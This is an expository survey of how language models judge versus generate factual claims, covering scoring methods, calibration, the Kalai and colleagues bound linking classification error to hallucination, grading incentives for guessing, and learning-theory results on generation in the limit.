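# Language models as implicit classifiers: judging claims and generating them

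## Judging a claim and producing one

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Researchers can test what a model has learned about a fact in two ways. They can ask it to produce an answer ("What is the capital of France?"), which is called generation, or to judge one ("Is Paris the capital of France?"), which is called verification. Several research groups have found that models verify more accurately than they generate, and they call the difference between the two scores on the same questions the generation-verification gap. The size of the gap, its causes and how much of it results from how the answers are scored are all open to debate.

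### From text to an answer

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as first mapping the text so far to a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, and then using that list to predict the next token. The mapping runs through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new hidden state for every token from the output of the layer below. Qwen-3 14B, a mid-sized model whose weights anyone can download, has 40 layers, hidden states of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. To generate text, software draws one token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, with no step that checks the finished answer.

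Language models are trained in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a huge body of text and produces a base model, whose probabilities approximate how often one piece of text follows another. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, and is often also meant to reduce falsehoods.

Language models still produce hallucinations, which are plausible false statements; *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) takes a similar definition from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Such errors occur partly because a model depends on its training data without having exact access to it, as the introductory guide *Language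 Models* (2023) points out. The model cannot look up a record, so it answers from probabilities that the training data helped to shape.

### Three ways to get a verdict

Take the capital of France again, with Paris and London as the candidates. One way to find out which of them a model favours is to compute the answer likelihood, the probability that the model would produce exactly that answer. For an answer *a* made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and a question *q*, it is the product

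P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁).

If the model gives "Paris" a higher product of token probabilities than "London", it ranks the two correctly. However, the correct answers "Paris", "Paris, France" and "the city of Paris" split the probability among them, which lowers the score of each. Longer answers also tend to score lower because their products include more factors below one. Some researchers correct for length by taking the *n*th root of the product, where *n* is the number of tokens.

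P(True) avoids most of this by having the model judge a proposed answer instead of writing one. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and read off the probability of the "true" option. That probability should be high if the proposed answer is Paris and low if it is London.

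A probe uses the model's hidden state instead of its output. The researcher feeds in the question together with "Paris", copies the hidden state *h* at some layer, and computes a weighted sum of its numbers, *w·h + b*, which a standard function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights *w* are trained on other question-answer pairs with known labels, while the language model is left unchanged. A probe that works shows that the hidden state carries information about correctness but, as Liu and colleagues state, it doesn't show that the model uses that information when it answers.

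The three methods would probably agree on Paris and London, but they can disagree on other questions. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
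|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and the bottom row counts the pairs in which the right answer scores strictly higher. This count is closely related to AUC ("area under the curve"), the usual measure for a score of this kind. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example is a single question chosen to illustrate a point, so it can't be used to estimate averages.

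### Reading the scores

The ranking in the probe's column is perfect, yet every score is below 0.5. A user who accepted only candidates scoring above 0.5 would reject all six, including Volvo Buses. The same cut-off applied to P(True) would accept both right answers and two wrong ones. Ranking candidates is a relative task, which depends only on the order of the scores. Accepting or rejecting a single candidate is an absolute task, which requires the scores themselves to be meaningful. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) traces this distinction back to work on databases of facts.

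A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave a well-calibrated model's AUC unchanged but make its probabilities far too low. Post-training can also harm calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that their post-trained models looked badly calibrated, though flattening the probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three different tests.

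Plain accuracy can be misleading when a test has more of one kind of candidate than the other. If nine of every ten candidates are correct, a judge that accepts everything scores 90%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of correct candidates accepted and the share of wrong candidates rejected, so the same judge scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50%. Davidson and colleagues also correct accuracy for any share α of wrong candidates by subtracting the larger of α and 1 − α, which is the score a judge would get by always giving the verdict that is right more often.

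Guessing scores 50% on a yes/no question and almost nothing on an open question, so raw scores on the two can't be compared directly. Davidson and colleagues report that, for basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right final score half the time. When asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%. The 34-point gap is misleading because 50% is far above chance for producing a score but equal to chance for judging one. Davidson and colleagues also consider disputes in which Alice and Bob give different scores for a game and Alice is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only Alice's score in about 70% of disputes (0.80 × 0.88), only Bob's in 2.4%, both in about 10%, and neither in 17.6%.

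Multiple-choice tests are worse, because the options themselves contain clues to the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without showing it the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, where chance is 10%. Some guesses made this way can involve real reasoning. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list containing Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it worked out that the question was about recycling. Either way, choosing among options is easier than verifying a claim, since the chooser knows that one of the options must be right.

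A stricter format puts each option to the model separately and gives credit only if every verdict is correct. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) reports that this cuts the chance score on its own five-option tests from 20% to about 3%. When Chandak and colleagues applied this rule to hard mathematics problems, most of the gap between verifying and generating disappeared. The model they tested scored about 50% at verifying and about 52% at generating, though the two formats agreed only moderately on which problems it got right. The rule is also harsh, since a judge that is right 95% of the time on each of ten options gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent.

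The size of a reported gap therefore depends as much on how the wrong answers were chosen as on the format. A model asked for the capital of France can reject "Banana" far more easily than "London" (an example from Davidson and colleagues). In *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful*, Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) built a set of 10,000 questions, each with ten wrong answers graded by plausibility. For the capital of the USA, New York would rank far above Memphis. The researchers asked five models whether each wrong answer was correct, counting only questions the model could answer. The models were worse at rejecting more plausible wrong answers.

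Wrong answers drawn at random are a poor test of how well a model judges answers, so Gekhman and colleagues sample them from the model under study. These are the mistakes the model tends to make, and Kadavath and colleagues found them harder to judge. Models of every size separated right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from smaller models. A verification score therefore means little without a description of the wrong answers used.

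### Searching for a birthday

Even a high score against fair candidates can fall well short of knowledge. Suppose a judge always accepts a person's true birthday and wrongly accepts 5% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy is 97.5%. Across all 365 dates, it accepts the right one and about 18 of the 364 wrong ones. Someone who picks at random from the accepted dates will get the birthday right about one time in nineteen.

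A one-in-19 chance is much better than one in 365. Nineteen is roughly the square root of 365, so the judge has supplied about half the information needed to fix the date. But this isn't knowledge of the birthday in any ordinary sense, and a model that answered by picking one of the 19 dates at random would be wrong about 95% of the time. The judge would have to reject more than 99.7% of the wrong dates to accept fewer than one on average. Ranking the dates by score doesn't solve the problem either. With an AUC of 0.95, which would look excellent in most papers, about 18 wrong dates on average score higher than the right one.

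Using a generator to verify answers is far easier than using a verifier to generate them, as Chandak and colleagues show by considering perfect versions of each. If a question has only one right answer, a perfect generator can judge any candidate by producing the answer and comparing the two. A perfect verifier can find the answer only by trying candidates until one passes. That takes at most 365 tries for a birthday but could take billions for the name of someone's spouse, and the number of tries can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Kalai and colleagues use the same idea, that generating a valid answer implicitly means judging every candidate, to derive a lower bound on how often a base model errs.

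When many answers are right, producing one can be easier than judging one. For example, it is easy to write down two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it is very hard, in general, to check whether two arbitrary networks differ in structure.

### Three kinds of gap

Whether judging is easier than producing depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues sort the gaps between the two reported in the literature into factual, computational and aesthetic ones. The factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when someone can't recall a name but recognises it in a list. They suggest that the way language models work widens this gap, because a verdict requires a choice between a couple of tokens, while an answer requires a series of choices from the whole vocabulary, any of which can go wrong.

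The computational gap is between checking a solution and finding one. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving the puzzle takes perhaps an hour. Computer scientists believe this difference is unavoidable for a large class of problems, though the conjecture that P does not equal NP remains unproved. The aesthetic gap is between recognizing good writing and producing it. A reader can see that Shakespeare is good without being able to write as well as he did. Models show something like this gap when they prefer a stronger model's text to their own.

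These gaps need not have the same cause, and a result about one kind is weak evidence about another. A model may check proofs better than it writes them because of the nature of proofs, which would be little evidence about how it handles facts such as birthdays. What follows is mainly about the factual gap, which is easier to study because a fact is either right or wrong and researchers can trace it to particular sentences in the training data, as they cannot do for good taste.

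The literature often conflates two questions about the factual gap. The first is whether a model verifies answers better than it generates them. Both sides of this comparison are outputs, with the model's answers or their likelihoods on one side and its verdicts when asked, such as P(True), on the other. The second is whether the model's hidden states verify answers better than its outputs do. Testing this means comparing a probe with both P(True) and answer likelihood. Gekhman and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" only if the answer to this second question is yes, and they require a score computed from hidden states to rank answers better than every score computed from output probabilities.

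In the Volvo example both answers are yes, since P(True) beats answer likelihood and the probe beats P(True), but neither result implies the other. A model could be much better at judging claims than at writing them even if P(True) expressed everything its hidden states contain about whether a claim is true. A probe could also beat P(True) just because it was trained on labelled examples, while the model was only given a prompt.

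## How errors in classification force errors in generation

A model that generates only right answers must give them nearly all its probability, so its probabilities can also be used to test which answers are right. Therefore, if a model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones poorly, and its output otherwise resembles its training text, it must sometimes generate wrong answers. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech turned this into an inequality that sets a minimum error rate for base models.

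### The Is-It-Valid task

The proof considers a finite set of plausible strings, which excludes gibberish. Each string belongs either to V, the set of valid strings, or to E, the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. For hallucination, an error is a string that contains at least one falsehood. The base model gives each string *x* a probability p̂(*x*), and its generation error, err, is the total probability it gives to E. The training text comes from another distribution, *p*, which Kalai and colleagues assume contains no errors. Real training text contains many errors, but the assumption lets them show that a model would make errors even if it were trained on perfect text.

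Each test item in the Is-It-Valid task is equally likely to be a valid string or an error. Valid strings are drawn from *p*, and errors are drawn uniformly from the set of all errors, *E*. The base model serves as the classifier. It accepts *x* if p̂(*x*), the probability it assigns to *x*, is greater than 1/|*E*|, and rejects it otherwise. This cut-off is the probability each error would get if the model generated only errors, all equally often. The classification error, err_iiv, is the share of test items the classifier gets wrong. Because half the items are valid, it equals one minus the balanced accuracy.

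The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term is δ = |p̂(T) − *p*(T)|, where T is the set of strings above the cut-off. It is the absolute difference between the share of the model's output that falls in T and the share of training text that does.

The proof adds up the errors on each side of the cut-off. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts as valid. Each appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. So above the cut-off, the generation error is at least twice the classification error.

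Below the cut-off, the classifier's mistakes are the valid strings it rejects. If a share *b* of the training text lies there, these strings contribute *b*/2 to the classification error, because training text makes up half the test. At least *b* − δ of the model's output also lies below the cut-off, by the definition of δ. Valid strings make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability 1/|E| or less. The rest, at least *b* − δ − |V|/|E|, must be errors. Since *b* is twice the classification error below the cut-off, adding the bounds for the two sides of the cut-off gives the theorem.

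The same proof covers a model that answers questions. The test then pairs each question with either a reply from the training distribution or a random wrong reply. The term |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays, each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the classification error is 0.10 and δ is 0.01,

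err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.01 ≈ 0.18.

A model whose probabilities sort birthdays with 90% balanced accuracy must therefore give a wrong date at least 18% of the time.

Much of the factor of two that makes generation look harder than classification comes from the difference in chance scores between yes/no and open questions. A balanced accuracy of 90% is 80% of the way from guessing to perfection, and at that accuracy the bound limits valid replies to about 82% of the model's output. In these terms, a base model's rate of valid output can't be much higher than its classification score corrected for guessing.

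### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Some models never make an error, so the bound would be false without δ. One answers "I don't know" to everything, and another recites training documents at random. All of the reciting model's output lies above the cut-off, provided there are fewer documents than possible errors. This model avoids errors but predicts new text poorly, because much of what people go on to write will not match any training document. δ is the share of new text that doesn't match.

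Pretraining penalises this kind of mismatch. The usual loss is the average of −log p̂(*x*) over training text. Suppose we take a trained model, multiply every probability above the cut-off by *s*, and rescale so that the total is still one. The slope of the loss at *s* = 1 is p̂(T) − *p*(T), whose size is δ. If δ isn't zero, the loss could still be easily reduced by slightly raising or lowering *s*. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

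A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single cut-off. A model that gives every string the same probability has δ = 0 but is useless. δ also describes the model's probability distribution over text, whereas calibration is usually measured with multiple-choice questions. On one such test, OpenAI found GPT-4 well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a method of post-training. Kalai and colleagues cite this result to support their assumption, but it doesn't measure δ directly.

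### Facts that appear once

The bound matters only when the classification error is large. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be large for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. They assume that each question about such facts has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independently of the other questions. Birthdays come close to this, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's.

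If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the trained model would be the same whatever the true date was, so we can treat the date as if it were chosen at random after training. If the classifier accepts *k* of the 365 dates, it accepts the true date with probability *k*/365 and a random wrong date with the same probability. Its chance of error is therefore one half, whatever *k* is. Doubling that, as the theorem does, gives a generation error of about one for these questions. The model's overall error is therefore at least about the share of questions whose answers never appeared in training, excluding those for which the response in the training text would be "I don't know".

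Nobody can observe that share directly, but there is a classic way to estimate it. Alan Turing proposed, in work I. J. Good published in 1953, that the chance of the next observation being something new is about equal to the share of the sample made up of things seen exactly once. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. With probability at least 99%, any training method satisfies

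err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If a fifth of the birthday examples are singletons, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This needs a lot of data. With a billion examples the term containing *N* is about 0.005, but with a million it is about 0.12, which would eat up more than half of the 20%.

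The singleton rate, sr, is a fraction of training examples, not of people. Suppose a training set has ten examples, of which eight give Einstein's birthday and two are obituaries that each give a different person's birthday. Two of the three people appear only once, but sr is 2/10.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where they called singletons "monofacts". That version did not include questions or the option to say "I don't know", and it assumed that no single unseen fact was much more likely than the rest. The 2025 paper removes these limits and derives the result from the Is-It-Valid theorem. It also shows that the bound is nearly the best possible, because a model that memorises every answer it sees, and guesses evenly among the possible answers when it has seen none, is calibrated and has an error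 rate of about sr.

The result fits the fact that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is close to zero. The result fits invented references less well. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so most titles should appear several times. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a base model to make references up, yet made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations.

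### Errors from the wrong kind of model

Kalai and colleagues attribute errors like these to poor models, meaning models that can't represent a pattern or haven't fitted it well. Their clearest example is a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two words before it. The task is to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", but the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it treats the sentences identically.

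For questions with exactly one right answer among *C* choices, a separate theorem gives err ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) × opt, where opt is the lowest classification error that any model of the given type can reach with any cut-off. For the trigram model, *C* is 2 and opt is one half, so it must get at least half of these completions wrong, however much training data it has.

Letter counting may be a modern example. Asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three each time. The model receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word out first and found the single D. The two models probably had similar training data, so the failure seems to come from representation.

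### Limits of the bound

A model can classify well and still generate many errors, which the theorem allows. Suppose the training text always gives the true date of one person's birthday, and the model gives probability 0.5 to that date and 0.5 to one particular wrong date. The classifier accepts both and correctly rejects the other 363. Its only mistake is accepting the wrong date, which comes up in one test item in 728, so its classification error is about 0.14%. All the probability lies above the cut-off for both the model and the training text, so δ is zero. Yet the model generates the wrong date half the time. The lower bound here is not above zero, so it gives no information about the model's error rate.

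Image models can also classify well while generating poorly. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a model that generates pictures of faces and can also classify them by hair colour, by checking which label makes a picture more probable. Early in training, it classified with 90% balanced accuracy while its pictures still had obvious flaws. Mixing the same unrelated images into the output for every label can make the output as bad as one likes without changing any of the classifications. Choosing a label for a picture isn't the same as judging a claim, but these examples show how little classification can constrain what a model generates. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) shows in theory how to turn a method for learning classifiers into a generator with few hallucinations, but this requires a separate procedure for drawing samples.

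In the birthday example, the test draws its wrong answers at random, so it would seldom include the one false date that a model generates for a person and classifies as correct. The model would reject nearly all of the other 363 false dates, so its generation error can be far above the minimum implied by its classification error. For the same reason, a low classification error on this test is weak evidence that a model could recognize its own hallucinations as false.

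The theorem also covers a narrower kind of judging than its name suggests, because its classifier only compares an answer's likelihood with a cut-off. Both sides of the inequality therefore come from the same output probabilities. P(True) or a probe might sort true claims from false ones much better, and the theorem would still hold. So it can't show that models verify better than they generate, or that they represent truth internally.

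For arbitrary facts missing from the training data, though, the argument does apply to the other methods. The true date had no influence on the trained model, so the hidden states can't contain information about it either. If a probe seems to identify such facts, its success must come from something else, such as a flaw in how the researchers built the test.

### Experiments and replies

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the main empirical test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often records repeated. As the singleton rate increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

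This is half the rise that the singleton rate alone would give. It is consistent with the bound only if miscalibration is at least about 0.5 at the top of the range, and miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. But Miao and Kearns didn't check the inequality term by term. They used it as a guide to whether one quantity should rise or fall as another changes, because the exact relationship varied with the model and the data.

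If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, deliberately making it less calibrated might reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating some of the training examples. In the bigram models, repeating about 6% of the data halved hallucination in some cases. They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. When the singleton rate was about 28%, showing T5-Small 5% of the biographies ten times at the end of training cut its hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Its miscalibration increased, as the theory suggests.

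The other models gave mixed results. The same treatment made two versions of GPT-2 hallucinate more when applied at the end of training, but cut their hallucination by 8–10% when applied at the start. The theory doesn't explain why the timing would matter so much. Miao and Kearns suggest that the architecture is responsible, since T5 processes its input in both directions and GPT-2 only forwards. The repetition also had a drawback for T5-Small. Its answers to direct questions about the biographies levelled off with the repetition, but kept slowly improving without it.

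These experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination in small models with tidy facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) builds on the bound and cites the simulations as confirming it. But Miao and Kearns did not test the classification half of the theory because, they explain, they can set the singleton rate through the training data but have no comparable way to control the Is-It-Valid error. The theorem is true without an experiment, but no one has measured how large the classification error and δ are in a full-sized base model, and so how much of its hallucination the bound accounts for.

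Published replies mostly accept the mathematics but dispute how much it explains. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) agrees that calibration and abstaining help, but objects that they don't fix errors caused by a wrong internal picture of the world. A model may also misread a document that a search correctly found. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) instead treats hallucination as a result of storing facts in too little memory. That could help explain the invented references, since a model can lack room for a title that appeared many times in its training data. Kalai and Vempala also mention limited capacity as a possible cause.

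Researchers disagree more sharply about whether hallucination is inevitable. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that it follows from the same principles that let models generalise, and that people should tolerate some of it, as they tolerate optical illusions in human vision. In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can always abstain. They describe a system that uses a fixed database of questions and a calculator, outputs "I don't know" for everything else, and never hallucinates.

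The example proves the point, but such a system is a very limited language model. Other theorists have shown that models that generalise beyond their training data face a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. The bound applies only to models with a small δ. Post-training can make δ large, so the theorem doesn't rule out using it to remove the errors that pretraining leaves.

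### Why post-training leaves guesses in place

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because developers choose and tune them by their scores on tests that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Someone with no idea of a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point by naming a date and no chance by admitting ignorance.

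Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors and 3 or 4 for an unhelpful one, so a model may still score higher by making something up.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models scored as follows.

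| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% to 20.2%. It had scored lower in the table because it withheld answers, some of which were right.

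The remedy they propose is to penalise wrong answers and to tell the model the penalty. Each question comes with a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *q* > *t*. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, 0.75 means 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 0.9 means 9. A target of zero is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school exams use them. The new part is stating the penalty in the question, so that one model can guess freely when guessing is harmless and hold back when it isn't.

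To follow this rule, a model has to estimate how likely its own answer is to be right. The 2026 paper tests a simple way of doing that on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. With ordinary questions and ordinary grading, this check reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it.

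With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. For a stated penalty of zero, the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, and it helped slightly. When they applied a penalty of 1 without stating it, the check still raised all four scores. That supports penalising errors more than it supports stating the penalty, although a hidden penalty gives the model no indication of how cautious it should be.

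None of this shows that grading causes hallucination in released models, because nobody trained the same model under two grading rules and compared the results. GPT-5-mini also fits the theory poorly, since OpenAI released it even though it declined to answer 63% of the questions and had lower accuracy as a result. Grading does create an incentive to guess, but developers evidently don't always follow it.

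The results with higher penalties suggest that incentives are only part of the problem. When the instructions stated a penalty of 3 or 9, the models abstained more often, but without the check all four still scored below zero. Each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. Even with the penalty stated, the models overestimated how often they were right.

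## Theoretical results that separate the two abilities

The Is-It-Valid bound suggests that generation is at least as hard as classification for a model whose output resembles its training text. Without that condition, generation can be easier, most clearly in a game where a learner sees only correct examples and has to produce new ones.

### Generating from an unknown language

A language here is any set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. In 1967 Mark Gold studied how a learner could identify a language from examples. An adversary picks a language *K* from a numbered list that the learner also knows. It then shows the learner the strings of *K* one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a language from the list. It identifies *K* in the limit if, after some finite number of steps, its answer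 is always right. Nobody tells the learner when it is wrong, and it never sees a string labelled as outside *K*. Gold showed that for many simple collections of languages, no learner can succeed. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections can be identified in the limit, and there are few.

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) changed the task so that the learner outputs a string after each example. The learner succeeds if, from some finite step on, every output is a string of *K* that the adversary hasn't shown yet. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning every collection whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on.

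In one of their examples, each language is a set of evenly spaced integers. Some languages have a smallest number and continue upward forever, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, while others extend in both directions. Suppose the adversary first shows 3 and 7. The spacing of *K* must divide 4, so *K* contains 11, 15, 19 and all later numbers in that sequence. The learner can output these forever, skipping any the adversary has shown, without knowing whether *K* is every integer, every odd number from 3 up, or something else.

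No learner can identify *K* in this collection. Suppose the adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. At some point the learner must guess "every number from 0 up", or it would fail when that set is *K*. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "every number from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. The adversary eventually shows every whole number, so *K* is the set of all whole numbers, and the learner guesses wrong infinitely often.

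For other collections, the learner might try generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples so far. This fails if the first language is the set of all whole numbers and *K* is the set of even numbers. The first language fits every example, so the learner may output odd numbers forever.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this with what they call critical languages. A language is critical if it fits the examples so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits them. *K* eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because the adversary must eventually show strings that rule out every earlier language that doesn't contain all of *K*. Each critical language also lies inside the previous one. At step *t*, the learner considers the first *t* languages and outputs an unseen string from the last critical one. Once *K* is critical and among the first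 *t* languages, the last critical language is *K* or a subset of *K*, so the output is valid, although the learner can't determine when it has reached this point.

### Judging one string and judging all of them

In this game, a judge can answer "no" for a given string until the adversary shows it and "yes" afterwards, and its verdict on that string will be right from some finite step on. Reaching a step at which the verdicts on all strings are right is much harder, because that amounts to identifying *K*. A generator can produce only strings that are certain to be in *K*, while a judge has to classify whatever string it receives. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) draws the same contrast for grammars that are already known.

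Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that detecting whether a generator ever makes an error is as hard as identification. Their detector sees examples from *K* and can check whether any string belongs to the generator's set of outputs, *G*. It must eventually settle on whether *G* contains anything outside *K*. A learner that can identify *K* can detect errors by comparing *G* with *K* string by string. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can identify *K* by testing each language on the list as if it were *G* and choosing the first one that fits the examples and passes. The examples eventually rule out earlier languages that lack part of *K*, and the detector eventually rules out those that contain strings outside *K*.

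Negative examples make detection possible for every countable collection. If the adversary goes through all strings and labels each one as inside or outside *K*, the detector can check each one until it finds a string that is outside *K* but in *G*. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training models on human feedback, though real feedback labels only a tiny fraction of possible statements. Their detector also judges all of a model's possible outputs together, so the difficulty of detection without negative examples doesn't show that judging a particular answer is hard.

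Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, let the learner ask whether particular strings belong to *K* instead of receiving labels. With unlimited questions, it can identify the language in any countable collection. A finite number of questions doesn't let it generate from any collection that it couldn't generate from without them.

### Covering the whole language

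Generating safely can mean leaving out much of the language. After seeing 3 and 7, the learner in the example can safely output 11 but not 5 or −1, although both may be valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their algorithm may generate from increasingly sparse subsets of *K*. They compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. A generator's breadth is the share of the language it covers.

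The strictest requirement is that, after finitely many examples, the learner can list the rest of *K* without further help. In the number example, the learner would have to decide whether 5 and −1 belong on the list, which would commit it to one language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) showed that such full coverage is as hard as identification, as Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) note in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*.

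Covering a fixed share over the whole game is much easier. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) puts the strings of *K* in a fixed order and measures the share of the first *n* that the learner ever outputs, as *n* grows. It proves that a learner can achieve a positive share with only finitely many errors. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raises the guaranteed share to one half, the best possible. The limit comes from the rule against repeating examples. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) explain in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* that the adversary can show about half the strings before the learner outputs them, even if the learner knows *K*. With *C* outputs per example, the limit rises to *C*/(*C* + 1).

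A generator can produce a large share of a language overall and still leave large gaps, so Kleinberg and Wei also measure coverage within every sufficiently large region of the language. For some countable collections of languages, an adversary can force this local coverage to zero. When strings are points in two or more dimensions, there may be no best generator, because doing as well as possible on one language can mean doing worse on another.

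Strauss and colleagues allow the learner to make errors forever, provided their share of the output tends to zero. For example, a learner that errs only at steps that are powers of 2, starting from step 2, makes 19 errors in the first million steps. This tolerance helps when the adversary never shows most of the language. If the adversary shows only 1% of it, the guaranteed coverage is 0.5% for a learner that must eventually stop making errors and 99% for one that may keep making them at a vanishing rate. The second learner mixes safe outputs with exploratory guesses. The measure counts a string however late it appears, so these guesses can become ever rarer and still reach most of the language. High coverage therefore doesn't mean varied output over any realistic period.

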